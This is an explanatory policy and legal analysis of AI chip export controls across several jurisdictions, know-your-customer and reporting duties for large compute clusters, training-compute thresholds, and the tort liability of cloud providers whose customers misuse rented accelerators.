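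Malaysia still has good reason to keep asking, because the Bureau of Industry and Security warns that it may put foreign companies involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the bureau did not publish evidence for each of the five countries. A government that wants its country taken off the list of five therefore has to guess what would be enough.

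Singapore has instead relied on fraud law. Its Strategic Goods (Control) Act follows the international lists and covers goods in transit, but ministers have said Singapore has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral controls. In February 2025 prosecutors charged three men with fraud by false representation, which carries up to 20 years in prison. The prosecutors allege that the men falsely told server suppliers the goods would stay with the authorized users. Officials said the servers came from Dell and Super Micro and the transactions were worth $390 million.

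Fraud law suits a trading hub like Singapore, where most of the activity that police can see is paperwork. Customers billed in Singapore accounted for about 18% of Nvidia's revenue in its 2025 financial year, but Nvidia shipped less than 2% there. Prosecutors have to prove that someone lied to the supplier, but not that the servers reached China or that American law applied to them. The offense therefore does not cover a reseller who told the supplier the truth, and it is harder to use if someone inside the supplier was part of the plan, as US prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case.

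Singapore rations new data centers because land and electricity are scarce. In 2023 it chose four operators to build about 80 megawatts of new capacity, mainly for their energy efficiency and economic benefit. One was a consortium that included ByteDance, and another was the Chinese operator GDS. The selection evidently did not screen out Chinese customers, and Singapore has no license like the American one for renting out accelerators.

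### China as buyer and as regulator

China restricts foreign accelerators mostly through unpublished instructions, such as the January 2026 order to stop H200s at customs. In September 2025, according to the *Financial Times*, the internet regulator told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia made for China. Two months later, Reuters reported that officials had told state-funded data centers to use only Chinese chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them.

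China's cybersecurity legislation also bars operators of critical infrastructure from buying products that fail a security review, and in 2023 the regulator used this power against the American memory maker Micron. Unpublished guidance is more convenient for the government because officials can relax it for ByteDance in the week of a trade negotiation and tighten it afterwards, and companies have no text to challenge. Nvidia can look up which chips the United States will license for export, but China publishes no comparable document on which chips it will admit.

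China now has an export control system much like the American one. The Export Control Law of 2020 and a 2024 regulation on dual-use items cover goods that leave China and, in some cases, what foreigners do with them later, as the US rules on reexports do. On 24 July 2026 the commerce ministry banned exports of dual-use items to 14 EU companies and research bodies, including the arms maker Rheinmetall, in response to EU sanctions on 14 Chinese firms. It also barred organizations and individuals abroad from passing Chinese-origin dual-use items to them, according to Xinhua's *China adds 14 EU entities to export control list* (2026).

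China defines dual-use items as "goods, technologies, or services", according to Xinhua. Unlike BIS, China's commerce ministry could therefore in principle require a license for renting Chinese computing power to foreign customers. It has no known rule of that kind and little need of one, because China has so few chips to spare.

### Huawei's Ascend chips

China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 prohibits any organization or individual from carrying out or helping to carry out discriminatory measures that a foreign state takes against Chinese citizens or companies. The victim can sue in a Chinese court to stop the violation and recover damages. The Nanjing Maritime Court has handled at least one such case, against a foreign company that withheld payment because of US sanctions, and the parties settled.

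In its guidance of 13 May 2025 on Huawei's Ascend chips, BIS named the 910B, 910C and 910D and warned that anyone who used them without permission risked violating General Prohibition Ten. BIS had first announced that using them "anywhere in the world" broke US law, but soon replaced that wording with a warning about risk. On 21 May China's commerce ministry replied that anyone who carried out or helped carry out the American measures might be breaking the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law.

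Suppose a German carmaker's subsidiary in Shanghai has contracted to buy 500 Ascend 910Cs to train a driver-assistance model. If the subsidiary installs them, BIS can say the guidance put it on notice, and the parent company may lose access to the Nvidia chips and American software that it uses in Germany. If the subsidiary cancels and cites the guidance, Huawei can sue it in China for helping to enforce a foreign restriction, and the Chinese government could take countermeasures against the group. German law gives the company no defense in either country.

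The conflict is limited because Chinese law does not oblige a private company to buy from Huawei. A carmaker that has not yet signed a contract can choose another supplier because its engineers already write software for Nvidia, but it becomes liable if it refuses Huawei in order to comply with the American measure. Companies therefore have an incentive to record commercial reasons and keep legal ones out of their emails, though a court may not believe the commercial reasons if the order was ready to ship. A company already bound by a contract has fewer options, and its safest course is probably to ask BIS for permission first.

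It is less clear whether General Prohibition Ten covers renting. A customer of Huawei's cloud never receives an Ascend chip, but the prohibition also covers "use", and someone who trains a model on 500 rented chips is using them in the ordinary sense of the word. BIS would have to stretch the wording of its rules less to cover these rentals than it did to control rentals of Nvidia chips.

### The rules compared

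| Jurisdiction | Main instrument | Chip | Rental | Training run above a compute threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Dual-Use Regulation 2021/821 | Yes, from a TPP of 6,000 | No | Yes, under the AI Act |
| United Kingdom | Export Control Order 2008 and assimilated dual-use list | Servers by 64-bit speed; chips probably by TPP | No | No |
| Japan | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act | Yes, probably by TPP | No known rule | No |
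| South Korea | Foreign Trade Act | Servers by 64-bit speed; TPP limit unclear | No known rule | Yes, under the AI Basic Act |
| Taiwan | Foreign Trade Act | Follows the EU list after a delay | No known rule | No |
| Malaysia | Strategic Trade Act 2010 | US AI chips leaving or in transit | No | No |
| Singapore | Strategic Goods (Control) Act; fraud law | Listed computers; lies to suppliers | No | No |
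| China | Export Control Law; unpublished import guidance | Yes, in both directions | Law covers services; no known rule | No |

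## Reporting and customer checks for large clusters

Export controls do not require anyone to tell the US government that a cluster in Virginia exists, or to check which American company is renting it. Lawmakers have tried to fill that gap with two duties. One is to report a large cluster or training run to the government. The other, called know-your-customer (KYC), is for compute providers to verify who their customers are and who owns them, as banks have done for decades.

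Reporting duties and customer checks each cover cases that the other misses. Google trains its models on its own chips, so no outside provider could check its identity, but Google could report the cluster. A criminal renting chips under a false name will not report anything, but a provider that checks identities may notice the false name. US officials have proposed both duties, but almost nothing remains of either today.

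### From the 2021 order to the 2025 revocation

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. It was meant to counter foreign hackers, who were renting American servers, using them briefly and moving on before investigators could identify them. Trump told the Commerce Department to write rules requiring US cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities. The department could also restrict accounts held by people, or from countries, with a record of abuse.

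Commerce did not publish a draft rule until January 2024, after President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 had added AI to the task. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required providers to collect every customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses. Providers would have had to verify only foreign customers and foreign "beneficial owners", meaning individuals who control a customer or own at least 25% of it.

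The identity check had no minimum size, so it applied to a free trial of one small server as well as to 10,000 accelerators. Providers had to make their foreign resellers run the same checks. BIS left foreign subsidiaries of US providers out of the definition of a provider, so a US provider could avoid the checks by selling through a subsidiary, unless the subsidiary counted as a reseller. Providers could apply for an exemption if they followed good security practices.

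A provider would have had to report any transaction that it knew could let a foreign customer train a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. Biden's order had set provisional thresholds for such models: more than 10^26 operations of training, on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. The cluster had to be in one data center, with its machines connected at over 100 gigabits per second.

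Biden used the same two figures for domestic reports. A company developing a model above 10^26 operations had to describe its training, its protection of the weights and the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23. Anyone who acquired a cluster above 10^20 operations per second had to report its existence, location and total computing power. Commerce began demanding this information in early 2024 under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government require information from industry. In September 2024 BIS proposed that companies report quarterly and include their plans for the next six months. It expected no more than 15 companies to have to report.

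Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had finished either rule. He did not revoke his own 2021 order, which appears to remain in force, but it places no duties on cloud companies without a final regulation. US providers therefore have no general federal duty to verify their customers or report their clusters. They still have to comply with sanctions, and § 744.24 calls for diligence on Chinese tenants in data centers abroad. Commerce could finish the rule on foreign customers without new legislation. It could probably also revive the domestic reports under the Defense Production Act if a president wanted them.

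### California's cluster clause

California's *SB 1047*, which the legislature passed in August 2024, is the clearest American example of a customer check designed for AI clusters. The bill was mainly about developers, but one section covered anyone operating a cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. The operator's duties began when a customer used enough computing power to train a "covered model", which at first meant one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million.

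The operator had to identify the customer, record how it was paying, and assess whether it intended to train a covered model. The operator had to repeat these checks whenever the customer returned with another job large enough to train such a model. It also had to log IP addresses and access times, keep records for seven years, and show them to the state attorney general on request. The most demanding requirement was that the operator be able to promptly shut down everything a customer was using to train or run its models. A first violation could bring a fine of up to $50,000, and fines for a group of related violations could reach $10 million.

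BIS had proposed light checks on foreign customers of any size. California's checks were heavier and covered Americans as well, but they would have applied only to a handful of very large customers. California's design seems better for AI, though it would have done little about the hackers Trump's order was meant to catch.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and he thought smaller, specialized ones could turn out to be just as dangerous.

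A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which places no duties on cluster operators. The only cluster it deals with is CalCompute, a public one that the state may build. The law applies to "frontier developers", which the National Law Review defines as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The law firm Orrick explains in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that this count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores. Frontier developers must publish a transparency report whenever they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. The heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

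New York's RAISE Act and a law in Illinois follow the same approach. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which are duties for developers. In April 2024, Mitt Romney and three other senators proposed that companies selling or renting large amounts of computing hardware vet their customers and report large purchases. The main AI safety bills of 2026 deal with developers and model testing, and none is known to include a clause like California's. The remote-access provision in the defense bill concerns compute providers, but as a matter of export licensing.

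### Whom the EU's threshold binds

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower. Under Article 51, the Commission presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market (the "provider") must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It then has to test the model for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

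The provider can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model is less capable than expected for that amount of compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold or change the threshold. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

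This part of the EU AI Act does not bind the owner of the cluster. A Texas company that trains a model in Texas and sells access to it in France has to notify the Commission. If a Chinese developer rents chips in Frankfurt, trains a model there and offers it only in China, neither the developer nor the German data center has to notify anyone under these rules. The rules apply to models that reach the EU market, so their threshold is a poor way to find out who is training models in the EU.

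### How many H100s reach the thresholds

An H100 has a rated speed of about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so developers get only part of that speed, called the utilization. Ninety days have 7,776,000 seconds, so:

number of chips = total operations ÷ (989 × 10^12 × utilization × 7,776,000)

| Utilization | H100s to reach 10^25 in 90 days | H100s to reach 10^26 in 90 days |
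|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4,330 | 43,300 |
| 40% | 3,250 | 32,500 |
| 50% | 2,600 | 26,000 |

At 40% utilization and a rent of $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10^25 operations, the EU threshold, costs about $14 million, and one of 10^26 costs about $140 million. DeepSeek used 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, which comes to roughly four-tenths of the EU threshold. A customer with 757 H100s, the limit under § 744.24, would need almost 13 months to reach 10^25 operations.

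The 2023 cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second was much higher than it looks. Biden's order did not specify a bit length, so the threshold could mean about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits or 50,500 at 8 bits. Either way, a developer could have used the 32,500 chips in the table to train a 10^26-operation model in three months without anyone having to report the cluster. The developer would have had to report the training run, but the government would have relied on it to do so.

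### What a provider can see without reading the data

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed customer checks with a threshold of about the total computing power used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Providers would monitor each customer's use and start the check before the customer reached the threshold. They would identify the company, its directors and its beneficial owners, ask what the computing power was for, and find out whether the customer was subletting it. They would report "high-risk" customers to the government, such as those with unclear funding or those asking for far more computing power than a leading model normally needs.

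Heim, Egan and six colleagues developed the idea in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which gives compute providers four roles: securing models and infrastructure, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules against violators. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further by proposing that providers log all access and usage. Regulators could connect this scheme to a mechanism for pausing AI development.

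A provider already knows how many chip-hours a customer has used, because it bills for them, and this sets an upper limit on how many operations the customer could have performed. A customer that has used less than 28 million H100-hours cannot have performed 10^26 operations at 16 bits, even at full utilization. Above that, the provider has to estimate the number of operations. The 90-day run with 32,500 chips takes 70 million chip-hours and could perform up to 2.5 × 10^26 operations, depending on utilization.

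Chip-hours alone do not show whether a customer was training a model or running one for users. Egan and Heim suggest looking at the type of cluster and how the chips are networked, which customers usually specify in their orders. Thousands of chips on one very fast network suggest training, while many small groups that rarely communicate suggest a chatbot service. This clue is weaker than it was in 2023 because a model trained with reinforcement learning spends much of its training time producing answers for scoring, which can look from outside like serving users.

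The provider also can't easily tell which chip-hours went into which model. A customer with 70 million chip-hours may have trained one large model or fifty small ones. A threshold on total usage therefore helps the provider decide which customers to ask, but the provider needs the customer's answer, or a much closer look, to tell whether a particular model passed the threshold for a single model.

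### Splitting, privacy, cost and foreign competitors

A customer can try to avoid a threshold by dividing a run among several providers, as with the limit on Chinese tenants. Bank customers split their cash transactions in the same way when the United States began requiring reports of those above $10,000, and Congress made this "structuring" a crime in 1986. Egan and Heim want providers to look for several accounts with the same owner and to share information about customers. Fear of antitrust law may discourage competitors from sharing, so Egan and Heim ask the government for guidance on what is allowed. Slow links between sites still hinder split runs, but developers are working hard to remove that obstacle for reasons unrelated to evasion.

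Providers can report usage without reading customers' data, which reduces the privacy problem. Even those that sell "confidential computing", which prevents them from reading the data, know how many chips they rented out and for how long. The identity check is more intrusive than the usage check, because Egan and Heim propose collecting owners' dates of birth, home addresses and government identification numbers. BIS decided against requiring national identification numbers in its 2024 proposal, judging them too burdensome and unnecessary. An AI company might worry more about business secrets, because a rival or a spy could learn a lot from a list of who is training what, and where.

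Checking customers can be expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022. They expect a compute scheme to cost far less because it would cover only a few very large customers of a few very large providers. That reasoning does not extend to BIS's proposal, which covered every account. In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, agreed with BIS's aim but argued that the rule would not work. Some earlier commenters had told BIS that serious attackers would get through an identity check anyway. They probably would if they wanted only one server, but it is harder to keep up a false identity while spending $140 million.

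The banking example also suggests that a reporting duty may achieve little without enforcement. According to Egan and Heim, US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and banks largely ignored them. Reports rose sharply only after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston.

The last objection is that customers who dislike the checks will rent abroad. For this reason, Feldgoise and Dohmen, in *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, supported the identity checks in the 2024 proposal but advised BIS to delay the reports on AI training until allies had adopted similar rules. The usual reply is that foreign clusters also run on American-designed chips, to which the United States can attach conditions. BIS has done so for rentals to Chinese companies since November 2026, which gives a data center in Osaka more reason to investigate its tenants than one in Oregon.

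### The 10^26 threshold after Anthropic's figures

All the training thresholds assume that dangerous models need more computing power than other models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) justified controls on large clusters partly by predicting that leading developers would train with many times more operations by the end of the decade. Anthropic told Willison (2025) that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26-operation model, but that future models would be much bigger.

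On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published figures that undercut this expectation. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A post on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), says Anthropic later clarified that the count includes reinforcement learning, so the company has not simply moved its computing power to a stage that Kaplan left out.

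Training a model with 5 × 10^25 operations takes about 16,000 H100s running for 90 days. Under Biden's order, the developer would not have had to report the run, and the cluster would have been far below the separate reporting threshold for clusters. SB 1047 would not have required the operator to check the customer. Under SB 53, Anthropic is a frontier developer if it has trained one model with more than 10^26 operations, but the law requires transparency reports only for models above that threshold. Anthropic publishes reports on its models anyway, but a less careful company could choose not to publish one for an equally capable model below the threshold.

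The EU's threshold holds up better, because a model can be well below 10^26 and still above 10^25. But Kaplan adds that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26, and the EU's margin will shrink if algorithms keep improving. If the computing power needed for the same result fell by two-thirds each year, a capability that once took 10^26 operations would take 3.7 × 10^24 after three years, which is below the EU's threshold.

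Another weakness, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, is that regulators often don't count some of the computing power used outside pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining took 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its Act, but developers now get much of their improvement from other methods, such as training a small model on the output of a large one. In Kaplan's data, for example, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

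Lowering the threshold is the obvious correction, but it would cover many more models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26. Kaplan's figures suggest that the second range may be too high. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, objects to a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 because it could burden small developers and give richer ones an advantage. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he compared that threshold with leading models at roughly 10^27. If Kaplan is right, a threshold near 10^27 would exempt most of Anthropic's 2026 releases.

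Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold that would cover any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. They forecast that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year, but a developer would need to know its rivals' secret figures to tell whether it was covered. This would fit poorly with California's criteria for updating its own definition. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, those criteria favor definitions that developers can apply before they start training and that outsiders can verify. The best argument for keeping a fixed number of operations is that it meets both criteria.

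*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using a compute threshold only to select models for closer examination, and updating it and combining it with other measures over time. Defenders of such thresholds never claimed that they measure danger. On the LessWrong page, Vladimir Nesov replied to backslashN that Kaplan's statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0 took about three times that. If so, the threshold still covers the most capable models when they first appear, but a competitor may match them a year later without crossing it.

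Kaplan would rather base limits on what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring and how much of the next model's development they carry out. These measure the danger more directly, but a regulator can apply them only after a model exists and with the developer's help. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies disclose how they divide all their computing power between research, customers and safety, and that an independent auditor check the figures. This would avoid counting operations for each model, and a company could not evade disclosure by training several smaller models instead of one large one.

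Identity checks depend much less on setting the threshold correctly, because a provider can find out who is paying for 1,000 H100s without knowing whether a model is dangerous. BIS already uses a limit of 12 million TPP for Chinese tenants abroad, which at 8 bits is about one sixty-seventh of the 2023 cluster threshold. A domestic KYC rule could use a similar figure and leave the detailed safety reports for much larger runs. It would affect many more customers than Egan and Heim had in mind, but most could satisfy it with the ownership documents they already give their banks.

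## Civil liability when a customer misuses a cluster

US compute providers have no general federal duty to check who is renting their chips. If a customer uses the chips to hurt someone, the victim has to sue for damages under tort law, which is mostly state law. Judges have few direct precedents, so they would have to reason from cases about web hosts, banks, gun makers and a mail-order pharmacy.

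In a hypothetical case, a customer uses a false company name and forged registration papers to rent 1,000 H100s from a provider in Virginia for three weeks. At $2 per chip-hour, the bill is about $1 million. The customer downloads an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights) and trains it further to find and exploit flaws in networks. The customer then runs it on the same chips to break into a hospital's network, and the hospital's systems go down for ten days. The hospital turns away ambulances, cancels operations and loses $20 million. The customer disappears, so the hospital sues the provider.

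No compute threshold would have flagged this rental. At 40% utilization, the chips could perform about 7 × 10^23 operations in three weeks, about a fourteenth of the EU's threshold.

### Negligence

A negligence claim requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty and a resulting loss. The hospital will most likely fail to establish a duty of care.

The Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American case law that judges often follow, says that nobody has a general duty to control what a third person does. It makes exceptions for special relationships. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's Supreme Court found such a relationship between a therapist and a patient who had confided a plan to kill someone. A company that rents chips to a stranger has no such relationship and knows nothing as specific about the customer's plans.

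The hospital would have a stronger case if it focused on the provider's own conduct in giving access to 1,000 accelerators to someone it had not properly identified. The newer Restatement (Third) accepts that conduct can be negligent because it foreseeably allows another person's misconduct. A judge may apply the ordinary duty of care if they see the case that way, but will probably dismiss it if they see it as a failure to police a customer.

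Courts have split over a similar question in banking. In *Huggins v. Citibank* (2003), South Carolina's Supreme Court held that banks owed no duty to a man whose name an impostor had used to get credit cards. In *Wolfe v. MBNA* (2007), a federal court in Tennessee held that a bank had to take care to verify an application. The hospital is further from the transaction than either victim, because the customer never used the hospital's name.

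The closest case about servers favors the provider. In *Doe v. GTE* (2003), college athletes sued a company that hosted websites selling secretly filmed videos of them. The federal appeals court in Chicago compared the host to a parcel carrier or a phone company, and noted that the athletes had cited no case requiring a service provider to protect strangers from its customers. The reasoning of New York's highest court in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001) leaves slightly more room for liability. The court rejected a duty for gun makers partly because the victims had not shown that the makers were a direct link to the harm and realistically able to prevent it. That may be easier to show for a compute provider, which deals with the wrongdoer directly and can switch the machines off.

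If the hospital can show that the provider owed it a duty, breach is easier to prove. A common test, from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), compares the cost of a precaution with the loss it would be expected to prevent. If the possible loss is $20 million, a proper identity check costing $2,000 is worth making when it lowers the chance of that loss by at least 1 in 10,000. A provider that accepted a $1 million order with only an email address as identification would struggle to defend itself, while one that examined the customer's documents and was fooled by good forgeries would have a decent defense.

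The provider will also argue that a criminal caused the harm. That is not a complete defense, because an intervening crime does not relieve a defendant of liability if its conduct was negligent precisely because it made such a crime more likely. But the hospital must prove that a better check would have made a difference. The customer might have brought better forgeries, gone to a careless competitor, or done the work more slowly on 100 chips.

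Courts also usually refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial loss, meaning loss that doesn't result from injury to the plaintiff's person or property. California's Supreme Court applied this rule in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) to local businesses that had lost customers during a months-long leak. The rule could bar the hospital from recovering most of its $20 million. The hospital could argue that scrambled files are damaged property, but courts are split on that question. A patient physically injured by the shutdown would not have this problem and could be the better plaintiff, but would face the same dispute over duty.

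Even if the hospital won, it might recover little from the provider. Many states divide damages by fault, and some assign a share to the criminal customer even when the customer isn't part of the lawsuit. If damages were $20 million and a jury assigned 85% of the blame to the customer, 10% to the provider and 5% to the hospital for its own poor security, the provider would owe $2 million.

### Entrusting chips to the wrong person

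Negligent entrustment is a narrower claim, against someone who supplies a thing to a person they know, or have reason to know, is likely to use it dangerously. The standard example is lending a car to a drunk driver. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), Florida's Supreme Court allowed the claim against a store that had sold a rifle to a visibly drunk man, who then shot his former girlfriend.

The claim avoids some of the argument about duty, because the duty comes from what the supplier knows about the particular person. It fails here because the provider lacked that knowledge and believed it was dealing with an ordinary company. The hospital would need facts that showed the customer was lying, such as a registration number that belonged to a bakery. It would also have to persuade the court that giving remote access counts as supplying a thing, even though the customer never touches the chips.

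### Helping a wrongdoer

The hospital would probably have to bring its claim for aiding and abetting, a form of secondary liability, under state law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, lets a victim sue "the violator," but its civil provision does not mention helpers. The Supreme Court rarely reads secondary liability into a federal statute that does not mention it.

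Three recent U.S. Supreme Court decisions nevertheless shape the argument over liability. The earliest, *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), arose from an ISIS attack that killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub. A victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under an antiterrorism law, alleging that the companies knew ISIS was using their platforms to recruit and raise money, and did too little to stop it. The Court unanimously rejected the claim.

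In *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), the court held a woman who had kept the books for her partner's burglary business liable for a murder he committed during a burglary. The *Halberstam* test for aiding and abetting has three elements. The person the defendant helped must commit a wrong that causes injury, and the defendant must be generally aware of playing a role in wrongdoing and must knowingly and substantially assist the wrong. To judge whether the help was substantial, courts consider the nature of the wrong, how much help the defendant gave and for how long, whether the defendant was present, its relationship to the wrongdoer and its state of mind.

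The Court read these as ways of asking whether the defendant consciously and culpably took part. The family could show that ISIS had committed a wrong and that the companies knew they played some role in its activities. But the companies treated ISIS like their other users, and nobody alleged that the attackers had used the platforms to plan the shooting. The family also identified no duty to cut off customers who used the service for illegal purposes. The Court added that even if such a duty existed, breaching it would not have turned inaction into knowing and substantial assistance.

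In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a lawsuit in which Mexico accused seven American gun makers of aiding sales to drug cartels. The makers knew that some dealers sold to traffickers, but they sold through independent distributors, and Mexico did not identify the dealers or show that the makers could. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that an ordinary merchant is not liable for every criminal misuse of its goods, even if it knows that some misuse will occur. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reproduces much of her opinion.

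Kagan contrasted the gun makers with the pharmacy in *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943). The pharmacy sold a small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain morphine tablets a month. An average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, so he was buying at least 300 times the normal amount. The pharmacy offered special discounts on the largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods after the Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source.

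The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* is the closest case to that of a cluster provider warned about a customer's misuse. Over about two years, record companies sent the internet provider Cox 163,148 notices linking its customers' connections to pirated music. Cox sent warnings and suspended some accounts, but it terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement while cutting off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. In March 2026 the Court ruled for Cox, holding that a service provider is liable for a customer's copyright infringement only if it intended the service for that use. Seven justices said a plaintiff can prove this intent only by showing that the provider encouraged the infringement or offered a service tailored to it, with no substantial lawful use.

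Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but would have applied the common law of aiding and abetting. Under that law, a person who knows that harm is substantially certain and acts anyway may count as intending it. Cox lacked that knowledge because a notice identified only an internet connection, and the pirate might have been anyone in the household or a neighbor with the Wi-Fi password.

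| Opinion | Provider that supplies everyone alike | Provider that someone warned |
|---|---|---|
| *Taamneh* | Not liable, even if it knows that some customers are criminals | Failing to cut the customer off is not enough; special treatment or encouragement might be |
| *Smith & Wesson* | Not liable for general knowledge of misuse | At risk if it knows which customer is breaking the law and promotes the sales anyway |
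| *Cox*, majority | Not liable for copyright infringement | Still not liable, unless it encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it |
| *Cox*, concurrence | Not liable | Possibly liable if it knew that a particular customer was substantially certain to infringe |

None of these decisions binds a state court hearing the hospital's claim, because each interprets a federal statute. State judges will probably still follow the reasoning of *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson*, which draws on the common law. The *Cox* majority's rule is easier to confine to copyright, and it has critics even there. *Getting Online Copyright Right* (Cotropia and Gibson, 2026) defends the result but argues that the Court distorted the ordinary meaning of "intent". *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) notes that the rule seems to discard the older test of knowledge plus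 a material contribution.

On the original facts, the hospital loses under every version because the customer deceived the provider, which therefore did not know about the attack. The hospital can show more assistance than the family in *Taamneh* could, since the attack ran on the provider's chips. Courts accept weaker proof of knowledge where the assistance is greater, but they still require some.

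Mexico had to prove aiding and abetting in *Smith & Wesson* because a 2005 statute shields gun makers from most ordinary negligence suits over criminal misuse. Compute providers have no such statute, so the case is less of an obstacle to the negligence claim than it may look.

### Defective products and dangerous activities

Product liability does not require negligence, but the Restatement (Third) defines a product mainly as tangible property and excludes services. Accelerators are tangible, but the customer rented only remote use of them. The hospital would also need to show a defect, and the chips worked as intended. It could call the lack of an identity check a design defect, but that complaint is about how the provider chooses customers.

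Courts are starting to apply product liability law to software, which could matter later. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued after her son killed himself following long conversations with a chatbot. A federal judge in Florida let her claims about the app's design proceed as product liability claims, and also allowed claims against Google, including one for aiding and abetting. She alleged that Google had helped develop the underlying technology as well as supplying cloud computing. The parties later agreed to settle before a jury could decide the case, so the ruling shows only that such claims can survive an early motion to dismiss.

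Under the Restatement (Third), an activity is abnormally dangerous, and so subject to strict liability, only if it is uncommon and carries a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. Renting out accelerators fails that test because the harm from misuse would not occur if the customer behaved reasonably. Courts have rejected the same theory for guns. In *Perkins v. F.I.E. Corp.* (1985), a federal appeals court held that selling handguns was not ultrahazardous under Louisiana law.

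The law professor Gabriel Weil argued in 2024 that courts should treat the training and deployment of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous. The case for doing so is much weaker against the owner of the chips than against a developer whose model causes harm that no known precaution would prevent.

### Whether Section 230 protects the provider

The provider will also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the 1996 law that protects websites from most suits over what their users post. Many courts allow the defense if the defendant provides an "interactive computer service", the claim treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of information, and that information came from someone else.

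The provider probably satisfies the first part, because the statute's definition includes services that enable "computer access by multiple users to a computer server". That describes most clouds, though it fits less well if one tenant has a dedicated cluster.

The customer supplied the attack code, and the provider can cite *Green v. America Online* (2003) to argue that the code counts as information. In that case, a user sent another user a program that froze the recipient's computer, and a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected AOL from liability for failing to stop it. If the hospital argues that the provider should have noticed and blocked the malicious traffic, the provider can rely on the same holding.

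But rented computing power is not itself information from another person. The provider's machines carried out the calculations, and the hospital's main complaint is that the provider rented them to someone it had not checked. The provider could have checked the customer without reading, editing or removing anything the customer wrote. The federal appeals court in California took a similar view in *HomeAway v. Santa Monica* (2019), when it let a city forbid booking websites to process payments for unlicensed rentals. It also held in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) that Section 230 did not block a claim about the design of Snapchat's own speed display.

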